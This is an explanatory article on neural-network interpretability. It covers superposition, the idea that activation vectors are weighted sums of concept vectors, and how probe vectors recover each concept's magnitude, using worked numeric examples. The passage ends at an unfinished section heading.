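# How one activation vector holds many concepts, and how each concept's magnitude is read off

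## Activations, vectors and directions

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many multiplications and additions. At any point between input and output, its state is a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the input these lists represent, and how. Such a property is called a *concept* or, in most papers, a *feature*. Much of the research assumes that each concept has its own fixed pattern of numbers, and that the network's state is the sum of the patterns for the concepts present, each multiplied by its concept's strength. If this is true, one list can represent many concepts at once, and fairly simple arithmetic may be enough to recover each concept's strength.

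### Neurons and their activations

A network is made of *neurons*, or units, each of which computes one number, its *activation*. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes how units influence one another, and its description still holds for today's networks. Each unit's activation is multiplied by the strength of its connection to the receiving unit, called the *weight*. The receiving unit adds up these products and applies a fixed function, its *activation function*, to the total.

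A common activation function is *ReLU* (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Suppose a neuron receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 3 and −4. The total is 6 − 4 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. If the second incoming activation rises to 2, the total becomes 6 − 8 = −2 and the neuron outputs 0. Without an activation function like ReLU, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

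Neurons come in layers. The activations of one layer, written as a list, form the *activation vector*, x. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 5, then x = (2, 0, 5). The number of entries, or dimensions, is d, so here d = 3. A language model has a separate activation vector at each layer for each position in the text. Each position holds one token (a word or a piece of a word).

### Vector arithmetic

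Vectors with the same number of entries add entry by entry, so (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1). Scaling a vector means multiplying every entry by the same number, so 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6). The *length* of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is Pythagoras's theorem extended to any number of dimensions. For example, (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Scaling by a positive number changes a vector's length but not its *direction*, so dividing (3, 4) by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

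The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 2) and (3, −1), it is 3 − 2 = 1. The weighted sum inside a neuron is the dot product of the incoming activations and the neuron's weights. When one vector has length 1, the dot product measures how far the other extends in that vector's direction. For example, (3, 4) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is the full length of (3, 4) because the two vectors point the same way, while (3, 4) · (1, 0) = 3.

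Two vectors are *orthogonal*, meaning at right angles, when their dot product is zero, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1). If two concepts have orthogonal directions, changing the magnitude of one does not affect the reading of the other. For example, adding any multiple of (2, −1) to an activation vector does not change its dot product with (1, 2). To compare directions regardless of length, researchers divide the dot product by both vectors' lengths. The result, called the cosine similarity, ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and is 0 for orthogonal ones.

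### The residual stream and the MLP blocks

Most large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they are laid out. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Attention layers, which move information between positions, then alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which work on each position separately. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running sum is an activation vector called the *residual stream*. If the embedding is (1, 0, 2), an attention layer adds (0, 3, −1) and an MLP block adds (2, 0, 0), the residual stream is then (3, 3, 1).

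The neurons proper are in the MLP blocks. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its weights, applies ReLU or a smoother variant to get its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier blocks would therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons add their vectors to the same stream.

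Unlike with neurons, nothing in the model's design makes one entry of the residual stream more meaningful than any other direction through it. For example, if a later neuron reads the stream vector (3, 4) with weights (1, 0), the dot product is 3. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and their dot product is still 3. Rotating every stream vector this way, along with every set of weights that reads from or writes to the stream, would change every entry but leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

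ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each entry separately. It turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −2) by a quarter turn first gives (2, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (3, −2) instead of (3, 0). The individual entries therefore matter inside an MLP block, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for entries that the design singles out in this way.

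The design of the residual stream gives its individual entries no special significance, but earlier work found that these entries do matter individually in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting weights during training, which rescales each entry separately.

### Directions that match no single neuron

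Some neurons seem to respond to a single concept, but others respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls the latter "polysemantic" and describes one in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the three had some subtle shape in common, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron strongly. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared shape.

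Their essay therefore ties concepts to directions, where a direction is any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. A direction can separate concepts that are mixed together in every entry of the vector. For example, let "cat" lie along (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6), which are orthogonal. A cat of strength 5 produces (3, 4), and a car of strength 5 produces (4, −3). The first entry is high for both, so on its own it looks like an unreliable detector. But the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 5 for the cat and 0 for the car.

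The design of the residual stream gives concepts little reason to line up with individual entries, so it would be odd if they all did. In an MLP block, ReLU gives them some reason to line up with neurons, but polysemantic neurons still appear in layers that use it. Olah and colleagues suspected that this happens when a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts are spread across neurons and share them.

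### One headline, several concepts

To predict what follows the headline "Unseeded teenager stuns champion in Wimbledon final", a language model could use the fact that the text is about tennis, that something surprising happened, that the winner is young, that the text is in English, and that it is a headline, which explains the present tense. These concepts apply to different degrees, since the headline is entirely about tennis but only partly about youth. At the last word, each layer has a single activation vector to represent all of this.

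Suppose the vector has three entries, and that tennis adds (1, 1, 0), surprise adds (1, −1, 0) and youth adds (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that the headline involves them at strengths 3, 2 and 1. The sum is

3 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (1, −1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (5, 1, 1).

The strengths 3, 2 and 1 are the concepts' *magnitudes*. They are hard to see in (5, 1, 1), but because the three concept vectors are orthogonal, we can recover each magnitude by taking the dot product of (5, 1, 1) with the concept's vector and dividing by that vector's squared length. For tennis, the dot product is (5, 1, 1) · (1, 1, 0) = 6 and the squared length is 2, so the magnitude is 3.

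Suppose the network also has a concept of royalty, which adds (1, 0, 0). A story about a young prince that briefly mentions tennis might have royalty at 4, tennis at 1 and youth at 1. Its activation vector is (4, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1), which is again (5, 1, 1). Two different texts now have the same vector, so no calculation on the vector alone can tell them apart. How can one vector hold many concepts at different strengths, and when can those strengths be recovered? A real model's vector has thousands of entries instead of three, but it also has to hold far more than four concepts.

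### History of the idea

The problem of representing several concepts at once predates language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) compared local representations, which give each thing its own unit, with distributed ones, which represent each thing as a pattern of activity across many units, with every unit taking part in many patterns. They liked distributed representations for the way they generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. Many of those units are also in the gorilla pattern, so the network will also predict that gorillas like onions. But if "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over the same units, it is hard to represent both at once. They proposed using a separate group of units for each role, one for whoever does the liking and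 another for whatever they like.

*Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, a 1987 conference paper by Smolensky, proposed storing everything on the same units, rather than in separate groups that can run out, by adding the patterns together. To record what plays which role, the network multiplies every entry of the thing's pattern by every entry of its role's pattern, then adds up the resulting patterns for all the pairs. Exact recovery is possible as long as each role has only one occupant and the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the role patterns are also orthogonal, the pattern that extracts an occupant is the role pattern itself. Overloading such a network blurs its contents gradually, whereas a network with dedicated groups works perfectly until the groups are full and then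 cannot store anything more.

In a longer 1990 article, Smolensky treated adding patterns as the traditional way for a network to hold several propositions at once, and already called it "superposition". He noted that n linearly independent patterns need at least n units. Adding can also create ambiguities that no choice of patterns avoids. For example, the two-letter strings ax, bx, ay and by can each be represented as the sum of a pattern for the first letter and a pattern for the second. Then ax and by together give the same total as ay and bx together, because both totals contain the same four letter patterns.

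Word vectors provided evidence that trained networks learn on their own to combine concepts by addition. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word after processing a large body of text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that "King - Man + Woman" lands very close to the vector for "Queen". This would happen if word vectors were sums of concepts. For example, if the first entry stood for royalty and the second for maleness, king could be (1, 1), man (0, 1) and woman (0, −1). The result would then be (1, −1), which is royal and female.

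Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector of a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had. "Tie", for example, can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. In their mathematical model, each weight equals the sense's share of the word's occurrences. They tested this by merging random pairs of words into made-up words, replacing every occurrence of the originals in Wikipedia, and training vectors for the new words. With ten pairs, vectors from the GloVe method had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77, far above what unrelated vectors of 300 entries would score.

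The same team then searched for a shared set of vectors that could be combined to build every word's vector, using at most five per word. A set of about 2,000 worked best, in a space of only 300 dimensions. The five vectors for "tie" are nearest to the words "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The last pair is an error of a kind the method often makes. These results are good evidence that vectors add, but weaker evidence about magnitudes in running text. A word vector of this type is the same wherever the word appears, so its weights reflect how common each sense is in general, not how strongly a particular headline is about tennis.

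Smolensky used "superposition" to mean adding patterns together, however few there were. In 2020, Olah and colleagues used the word for the crowding they suspected behind polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which people often take as the source of the name, uses it for a network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and shows small trained networks doing this. The paper credits Arora and colleagues with the earliest use of the idea in artificial networks that its team knew of. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, keep the 2022 meaning and ask how far the crowding can go before a dot product no longer recovers each concept.

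## What it means for activations to be a weighted sum of concepts

In the tennis example, the vector (5, 1, 1) was the sum of three concept vectors multiplied by 3, 2 and 1. The general claim is that every activation vector at a given layer has this form:

x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + ... + z_m a_m.

Here m is the number of concepts, z_i is the magnitude of concept i in the current text, and a_i is the concept's *representation vector*, the list of d numbers that the concept adds to x when its magnitude is 1. The representation vectors are the same for every text, but the magnitudes change, and most of them are zero on any one text. If we put the representation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A, called the *dictionary*, we can write the formula as x = Az, where z is the list of all m magnitudes. For the headline, the columns of A are (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and z =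 (3, 2, 1).

Garg and colleagues treat each magnitude as a property of the text alone. Whether a text is about dogs does not depend on which model processes it, so the model determines only the representation vectors. Computing the magnitudes from the words may take many nonlinear steps, but only the last step, from magnitudes to activation vector, has to be linear.

We learn very little from the formula until someone specifies the concepts. Any vector is a weighted sum of its own entries, since (5, 1, 1) = 5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1), so the formula is always true if properties like "the first entry is high" count as concepts. The choice of concepts can also decide the result of a test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained on Othello game records. Linear readers of the model's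 activations could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead.

The formula is a stronger claim if it also requires sparsity, meaning that at most k concepts are active on any one text. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a sparse dictionary exists, that the activation vector determines the magnitudes, and that the texts cover every combination of k concepts richly enough. They prove that no other dictionary can then reproduce all the vectors exactly with fewer active concepts per text, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active concepts on some texts. They illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, this person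 needs a second word that cancels the sidewalk. Because the theorem assumes that a sparse dictionary exists, it does not show that a real model has one.

### Neurons and readers

Under this formula, every concept has its own neuron only if each representation vector has a single nonzero entry. Elhage and colleagues call this case "basis-aligned" and list it as the strictest of four properties a representation might have. They expect the weighted sum to be widespread and alignment with neurons to occur only sometimes.

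The formula also doesn't imply linear accessibility, the claim that one dot product per concept recovers each magnitude within a set error. The royalty example in the previous section obeyed the formula, yet no method, linear or nonlinear, could recover its magnitudes. A concept can also be linearly accessible without fitting the formula. Suppose a concept of magnitude z produces the vector (z, z²). The dot product with (1, 0) returns z exactly. But magnitude 1 gives (1, 1) and magnitude 2 gives (2, 4), which point in different directions, so the concept has no fixed representation vector.

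*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the vector that adds a concept and the vector that reads it are also different kinds of object, because they respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) and the vector that reads it is (0.5, 0.5), so the reading is 1. If we double the first entry of every activation vector, the concept adds (2, 1). To keep the reading at 1, we have to halve the first entry of the reading vector, making it (0.25, 0.5).

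### Olah's two conditions

*Toy Models of Superposition* called a representation linear if concepts correspond to directions, and then wrote activations as a weighted sum of those directions. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, acknowledged that this definition had combined two claims: that concepts are one-dimensional, so a single number describes each, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, whatever their dimension. He proposed reserving "linear" for the mathematical behavior and named two conditions for it.

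"Composition as Addition" means that when two concepts are present, their contributions add. Tennis contributes the same vector whether or not the text is also surprising. "Intensity as Scaling" means that a stronger concept contributes the same vector multiplied by a larger number. If tennis at magnitude 3 contributes (3, 3, 0), at magnitude 6 it contributes (6, 6, 0). Both properties still hold if a constant vector is added to every activation vector, since this only moves the zero point. For a concept without degrees, such as a particular mountain, intensity has to mean how strongly the model represents the concept, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

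Real networks can break these conditions. Lee and colleagues cite work that found that GRUs, an older type of language network, encode a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. Multiplying such a vector by 2 moves it to a different layer, so it represents a different position rather than the same position more strongly.

Olah considers linear behavior much more important than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods can handle multidimensional concepts with little change, but if concepts do not add and scale, researchers have to start again on basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover each concept's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure how to formalize it and whether it belonged in the definition.

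The two conditions describe what it takes for one concept to be linear, but not how many of a network's concepts meet them. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some of a network's concepts are linear, from a strong one, that all or nearly all are. It describes the weak version as well supported and the strong version as much more speculative.

### Reasons to expect sums

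The main reason Elhage and colleagues give for storing concepts linearly is that the next layer can then "select" a concept in a single step. For example, a neuron can read the magnitude of tennis from (5, 1, 1) using only the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the model stored that magnitude as the product of two entries, no weighted sum could extract it, and the model would need another layer to compute it.

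This is a good reason to expect concepts to be easy to read, but a weaker reason to expect them to add and scale. Garg and colleagues single out this passage for treating the two as equivalent, and the (z, z²) example above shows a concept that a neuron can select in one step although it does not scale. The argument also depends on how inefficient an extra step is. Elhage and colleagues accept that several layers together can decode a nonlinear representation. They expect such representations to be generally inefficient, but they present this as an intuition, not a result. A model with dozens of layers may be able to use a few of them for decoding.

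Another reason they give is that simple computations produce sums. A neuron whose weights match some pattern responds more strongly the better the input fits that pattern. In the residual stream, part of this is true by design, because each MLP block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron. But the weights in that sum are neuron activations, and many neurons are polysemantic, so their activations are often not the magnitudes of anything a person would call a concept.

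Elhage and colleagues also argue that shared directions help a network generalize, much as shared units did in Hinton and colleagues' example of chimpanzees and gorillas. This explains why training might favor sums for properties that many inputs share. The argument is weaker for a fact that has little in common with anything else.

Two analyses reviewed by Lee and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, linear structure must appear in a model that scores each possible next token by the dot product of the activation vector with a vector for that token. Only the last layer of a language model works like this, so the proofs don't cover the middle layers, where most interpretability research takes place. Together, these reasons make weighted sums a sensible first guess, but measurements are needed to settle the matter.

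### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the best-known challenge to one-dimensional concepts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They started from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a dictionary, and grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, they found separate groups in which the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

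If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, each day's position takes two numbers to specify. With Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees around, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Both have a dot product of 0.62 with Monday's vector, so that value doesn't distinguish them, and no other single direction keeps the days in order either. With both numbers, adding or subtracting days is a rotation. For example, rotating Monday by 102.9 degrees moves it forward two days to Wednesday.

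Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so having the circles does not guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

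The team then edited the activation vectors of Mistral and Llama at the word for the starting day or month. In the plane containing the circle, they moved the vector's point to where a different day or month belongs, and they replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. If the model uses the position on the circle, its answer should change to match the new starting point. In the early layers, this edit worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt containing that other day or month. The team also tried points at many angles and distances from the circle's center and found that the angle determines which day Mistral uses.

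This is strong evidence that the circle matters for the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether the circle is a single two-dimensional concept. Engels and colleagues count a concept as truly multidimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other, so the test is hard to pass by accident. But the definition only considers splits into parts at right angles to each other, so it does not rule out seven one-dimensional concepts, one per day, whose representation vectors overlap.

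Olah replied that a circle is compatible with linearity in either case. Let the weekday contribute r × (cos θ × u + sin θ × v), where u and v are fixed vectors at right angles, θ gives the day and r gives the intensity. This contribution adds to those of other concepts, and doubling r doubles it, so it meets both conditions for linearity. Each day has its own angle, and so its own ray from zero, along which only the intensity changes. A researcher interested only in Tuesday can treat its ray as an ordinary one-dimensional concept. Engels and colleagues agree. They call their circles linear because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space, and nonlinear only because that part has more than one dimension. They also noticed that the points spread out with intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

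The drawback of this flexibility is that neighboring meanings have similar vectors. In the seven-day circle, a readout that uses Tuesday's vector also returns 0.62 when the day is Monday. The overlap between neighbors grows as the circle holds more values.

To tell one continuous concept from a collection of separate ones, Olah suggested checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had found a similar effect in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's vector toward the previous day and "very late" moved it toward the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion. They found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", cause shifts of similar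 size. Almost all the information about the hour lies outside the weekday plane. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in the direction that encodes the hour changed the prediction by one to two hours.

When a prompt was evenly ambiguous between two days, the vector stayed on one day's ray instead of falling between the two, and moved 21–27% closer to the center. Olah's rays should behave this way if intensity reflects how strongly the text indicates a day. Gupta and colleagues also took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven vectors together and left their arrangement intact, as expected if concepts combine by addition.

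For weekdays in this model, seven rays describe the data better than a continuous ring. Weekdays are an easy case because there are only seven of them, and quantities with many values may be different. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that tracks how many characters a line of text contains, using ten dictionary entries that are each active over a range of counts. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that 38 night-sky objects lie on a sphere inside Mistral Large 2.

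The circular order can arise in at least two ways, which Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a small network to compress lists of which words occur together in Wikipedia text. January appears near February and December more often than near August, and the twelve months, each a separate one-dimensional concept, were arranged in a circle. A different network, trained on the same kind of wrap-around addition as the calendar questions, had no such correlations but still formed a circle, because it had learned the sine and cosine of each number as two linearly readable quantities. Keeping only those quantities left accuracy at 94%, and removing them cut it to 3%. Both circles fit x = Az, but the concepts in them differ, and a plot of the circle alone does not show which kind it is.

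### The binding problem

A harder case for plain sums is a text about a red circle and a blue square. If every concept has magnitude 1, the activation vector is

a_red + a_circle + a_blue + a_square.

A text about a blue circle and a red square gives the same total as one about a red circle and a blue square. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates this ambiguity with a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck, and Smolensky found it in two-letter strings. More dimensions would not help, because even if all four vectors are orthogonal and we can read every magnitude perfectly, the magnitudes do not record which color belongs to which shape.

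One solution is to give each combination its own direction, so that the vector is a_red-circle + a_blue-square. In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Olah discusses such a code, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, which can hold any set of colored shapes. But ten colors and ten shapes now require 100 directions instead of 20, and what the network learns about red circles no longer carries over to red squares. The code can also mislead researchers, because a linear reader trained to detect "red" would succeed by adding up all the red combinations, even though the code has no separate concept of red.

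Wattenberg and Viégas describe a cheaper solution, in which the network multiplies the vector for each object by a different matrix before adding:

x = M_1(a_red + a_circle) + M_2(a_blue + a_square).

Swapping the colors changes x by (M_1 − M_2)(a_blue − a_red), which is nonzero for almost any choice of the two matrices. Attention layers similarly apply a matrix when they pass information from one token to another. The result is still a weighted sum, but of a longer list of concepts, because "red" now has two representation vectors, M_1 a_red for the first object and M_2 a_red for the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo" features and warn that they could confuse attempts to steer a model, since a researcher might find one copy while the model uses the other.

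A language model can also avoid the problem by spreading the objects over several tokens. In "The square is red. The circle is blue.", it can represent "square" and "red" in the activation vectors of the first sentence, and "circle" and "blue" in those of the second. It can also mark the tokens that belong together with a shared tag, a vector that means only "first pair" or "second pair".

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for information about more than one object in the activation at a single token. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained linear readers to recover every character's trait from activations at the tokens that followed. One reader specialized in the character being described and another in the previous character. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so "this character is brave" and "the previous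 character is brave" have largely separate directions, much like the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas had predicted.

The model makes only limited use of the second set. When Bogdan and Lindsey altered the previous-character information, the model answered "Who came after Alice?" differently. The same kind of change had almost no effect on which character the model named as the tall one, even though the linear reader could extract that information there. For such questions, the model used information from the tokens where it had first read about the character.

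That strategy fails when a sentence forces two pairs onto one token, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." When asked what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B did little better than chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 often answered wrongly. Most models were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence, so the difficulty comes from binding two pairs on the same token. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got even the compressed version right. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these two models have developed a better way to separate the pairs, but both models are closed and their method remains unknown.

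## Reading magnitudes exactly when concepts do not outnumber dimensions

Suppose we know every concept's representation vector and want the magnitudes behind a particular activation vector. One dot product per concept returns them exactly if three premises hold:

1. The activation vector is a weighted sum of representation vectors: x = z_1 a_1 + ... + z_m a_m.
2. The dot product of a vector b with a sum is the sum of its dot products with the parts, so b · x = z_1 (b · a_1) + ... + z_m (b · a_m).
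3. For concept i, there is a vector b_i whose dot product with a_i is 1 and whose dot product with every other representation vector is 0.

If we use b_i in the second line, every term vanishes except z_i × 1, so b_i · x = z_i. The vector b_i is the concept's *probe vector*. This result holds however many concepts are active at once, so we don't need to assume sparsity.

The first premise is the claim about networks from the previous section, the second is arithmetic and always true, and the third depends on how the representation vectors are arranged. Garg and colleagues use the same sum to show what happens when the third premise fails. If b_i · a_j is 0.2 instead of 0, concept j adds 0.2 × z_j to the reading of concept i. This unwanted contribution is called *interference*.

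### Orthogonal and overlapping directions

If the representation vectors are orthogonal, each probe vector is the representation vector divided by its squared length. In the headline example, tennis has the probe vector (0.5, 0.5, 0). If a representation vector also has length 1, it is its own probe vector, and we can safely speak of "the direction" of a concept.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the overlapping case with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, but their dot product is 0.6, so they are not orthogonal. A text with cat at magnitude 2 and happy at magnitude 5 has the activation vector

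x = 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4).

The dot product of x with each representation vector gives the wrong magnitude for both concepts. For cat, it is 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 instead of 2, because it includes 60% of happy's magnitude. For happy, it is 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2 instead of 5, because it includes 60% of cat's magnitude.

To read cat correctly, we need a vector that ignores happy, so it has to be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, −0.75) is, and its dot product with a_cat is 1. For happy, the vector (0, 1.25) is at right angles to a_cat and gives 1 on a_happy. The readings are now

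(1, −0.75) · (5, 4) = 5 − 3 = 2 and (0, 1.25) · (5, 4) = 5.

The direction of cat's probe vector depends more on a_happy than on a_cat. In two dimensions, a_happy fixes the line it must lie on, and a_cat only determines its length and which way it points along that line. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on what the model has to cancel out.

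We measure a concept's magnitude with its probe vector, but to change that magnitude without affecting other concepts, as when steering a model, we add its representation vector. Adding the representation vector a_cat to (5, 4) gives (6, 4), where cat reads 3 and happy still reads 5. Adding the probe vector b_cat instead gives (6, 3.25), where cat reads 3.56 and happy drops to 4.06. Other papers call representation and probe vectors "patterns" and "filters", or, as in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), encoding and decoding directions.

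### The inverse formula

With many concepts, matrix algebra gives all the probe vectors at once. Let Aᵀx be the list of dot products between x and the representation vectors, which was (5, 6.2) in the example. Since x = Az, this list equals (AᵀA)z. The matrix AᵀA contains the dot product of every representation vector with every other. For cat and happy, it has 1s on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and multiplying it by the true magnitudes (2, 5) gives the mixed readings (5, 6.2). Multiplying by its inverse undoes the mixing:

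z = (AᵀA)⁻¹ Aᵀx.

The probe vectors are therefore the columns of B = A(AᵀA)⁻¹. In the example, (AᵀA)⁻¹ has 1.5625 on the diagonal and −0.9375 elsewhere, so b_cat = 1.5625 × a_cat − 0.9375 × a_happy = (1, −0.75), as before.

The inverse exists only if the representation vectors are linearly independent. They were not in the headline example, because royalty's vector (1, 0, 0) is half of tennis plus half of surprise. Any probe vector that gives 0 on both tennis and surprise must also give 0 on royalty, so it can't give the required 1. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d linearly independent vectors, so the method cannot work for the whole dictionary when m is greater than d. Even when m is no greater than d, the vectors can be dependent. For example, three vectors that lie in the same plane are dependent even in a space of a thousand dimensions.

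When m is smaller than d, each concept has many exact probe vectors, and the formula gives the shortest one. If the dictionary contained only tennis and surprise, (0.5, 0.5, 7) would read tennis just as well as (0.5, 0.5, 0), because both concepts' vectors are zero in the third entry.

Each probe vector also depends on the whole dictionary. If cat were the only concept, its probe vector would be (1, 0), and adding happy changes it to (1, −0.75). A researcher who didn't know about happy would use (1, 0), read cat's magnitude as 5 instead of 2, and couldn't detect the mistake from the calculation alone.

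### The cost of overlap

Real activation vectors also contain things that are not in the dictionary. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) groups random variation with the contributions of other concepts, since both act as noise when we estimate one concept. If we add noise e to the activation vector, the reading becomes z_i + b_i · e. If the entries of e vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, the error in the reading has standard deviation σ times the length of b_i, so a longer probe vector amplifies noise more.

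Overlap makes probe vectors longer. If a_i has length 1, then b_i needs a length of 1/cos φ to make the dot product 1, where φ is the angle between the two. Now take two representation vectors at an angle θ. Cat's probe vector is at right angles to a_happy, so its angle to a_cat is 90° − θ and its length is

1/cos(90° − θ) = 1/sin θ.

For cat and happy, θ is about 53 degrees and the length is 1.25. At 30 degrees the length is 2, at 10 degrees it is 5.8, and at 1 degree it is 57. We can still recover the magnitudes exactly at 1 degree, but only if there is almost no noise.

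With more than two concepts, θ is the angle between a_i and the closest weighted sum of all the others, so small overlaps can add up. Suppose a concept has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each of ten other concepts, which are orthogonal to one another. The ten together account for 10 × 0.3² = 90% of its squared length, so its probe vector has length 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.2.

An exact probe vector is therefore not always the most accurate one. Suppose cat and happy are 10 degrees apart, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1, and happy's magnitude varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The exact probe vector has a typical error of 5.8. Using a_cat itself as the probe vector adds nearly all of happy's magnitude to the reading but amplifies the noise much less, so the typical error is about 1.1. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*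 (Vompa, 2026) describes noise and interference as sharing one error budget, because the variances of independent errors add. The best probe vector minimizes the total error, which usually means allowing some interference.

Garg and colleagues show that a concept's representation vector and probe vector can be very different when nothing limits their lengths. In a simplified version of their construction, take one vector c_i per concept and two extra vectors, p and q, all of length 1 and orthogonal to one another. Let concept i have the representation vector a_i = c_i + 3p and the probe vector b_i = c_i + 3q. Every reading is exact, because p appears only in the representation vectors and q only in the probe vectors, so neither contributes to the dot product between them. Yet any two concepts' representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each concept's probe vector has a similarity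 of only 0.1 with its own representation vector. The 3q term is unnecessary, since c_i alone would read just as exactly and is less than a third as long as b_i. If both vectors must have length 1 and the reading must be exact, they have to be identical, because two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only when they are the same.

### Constant offsets

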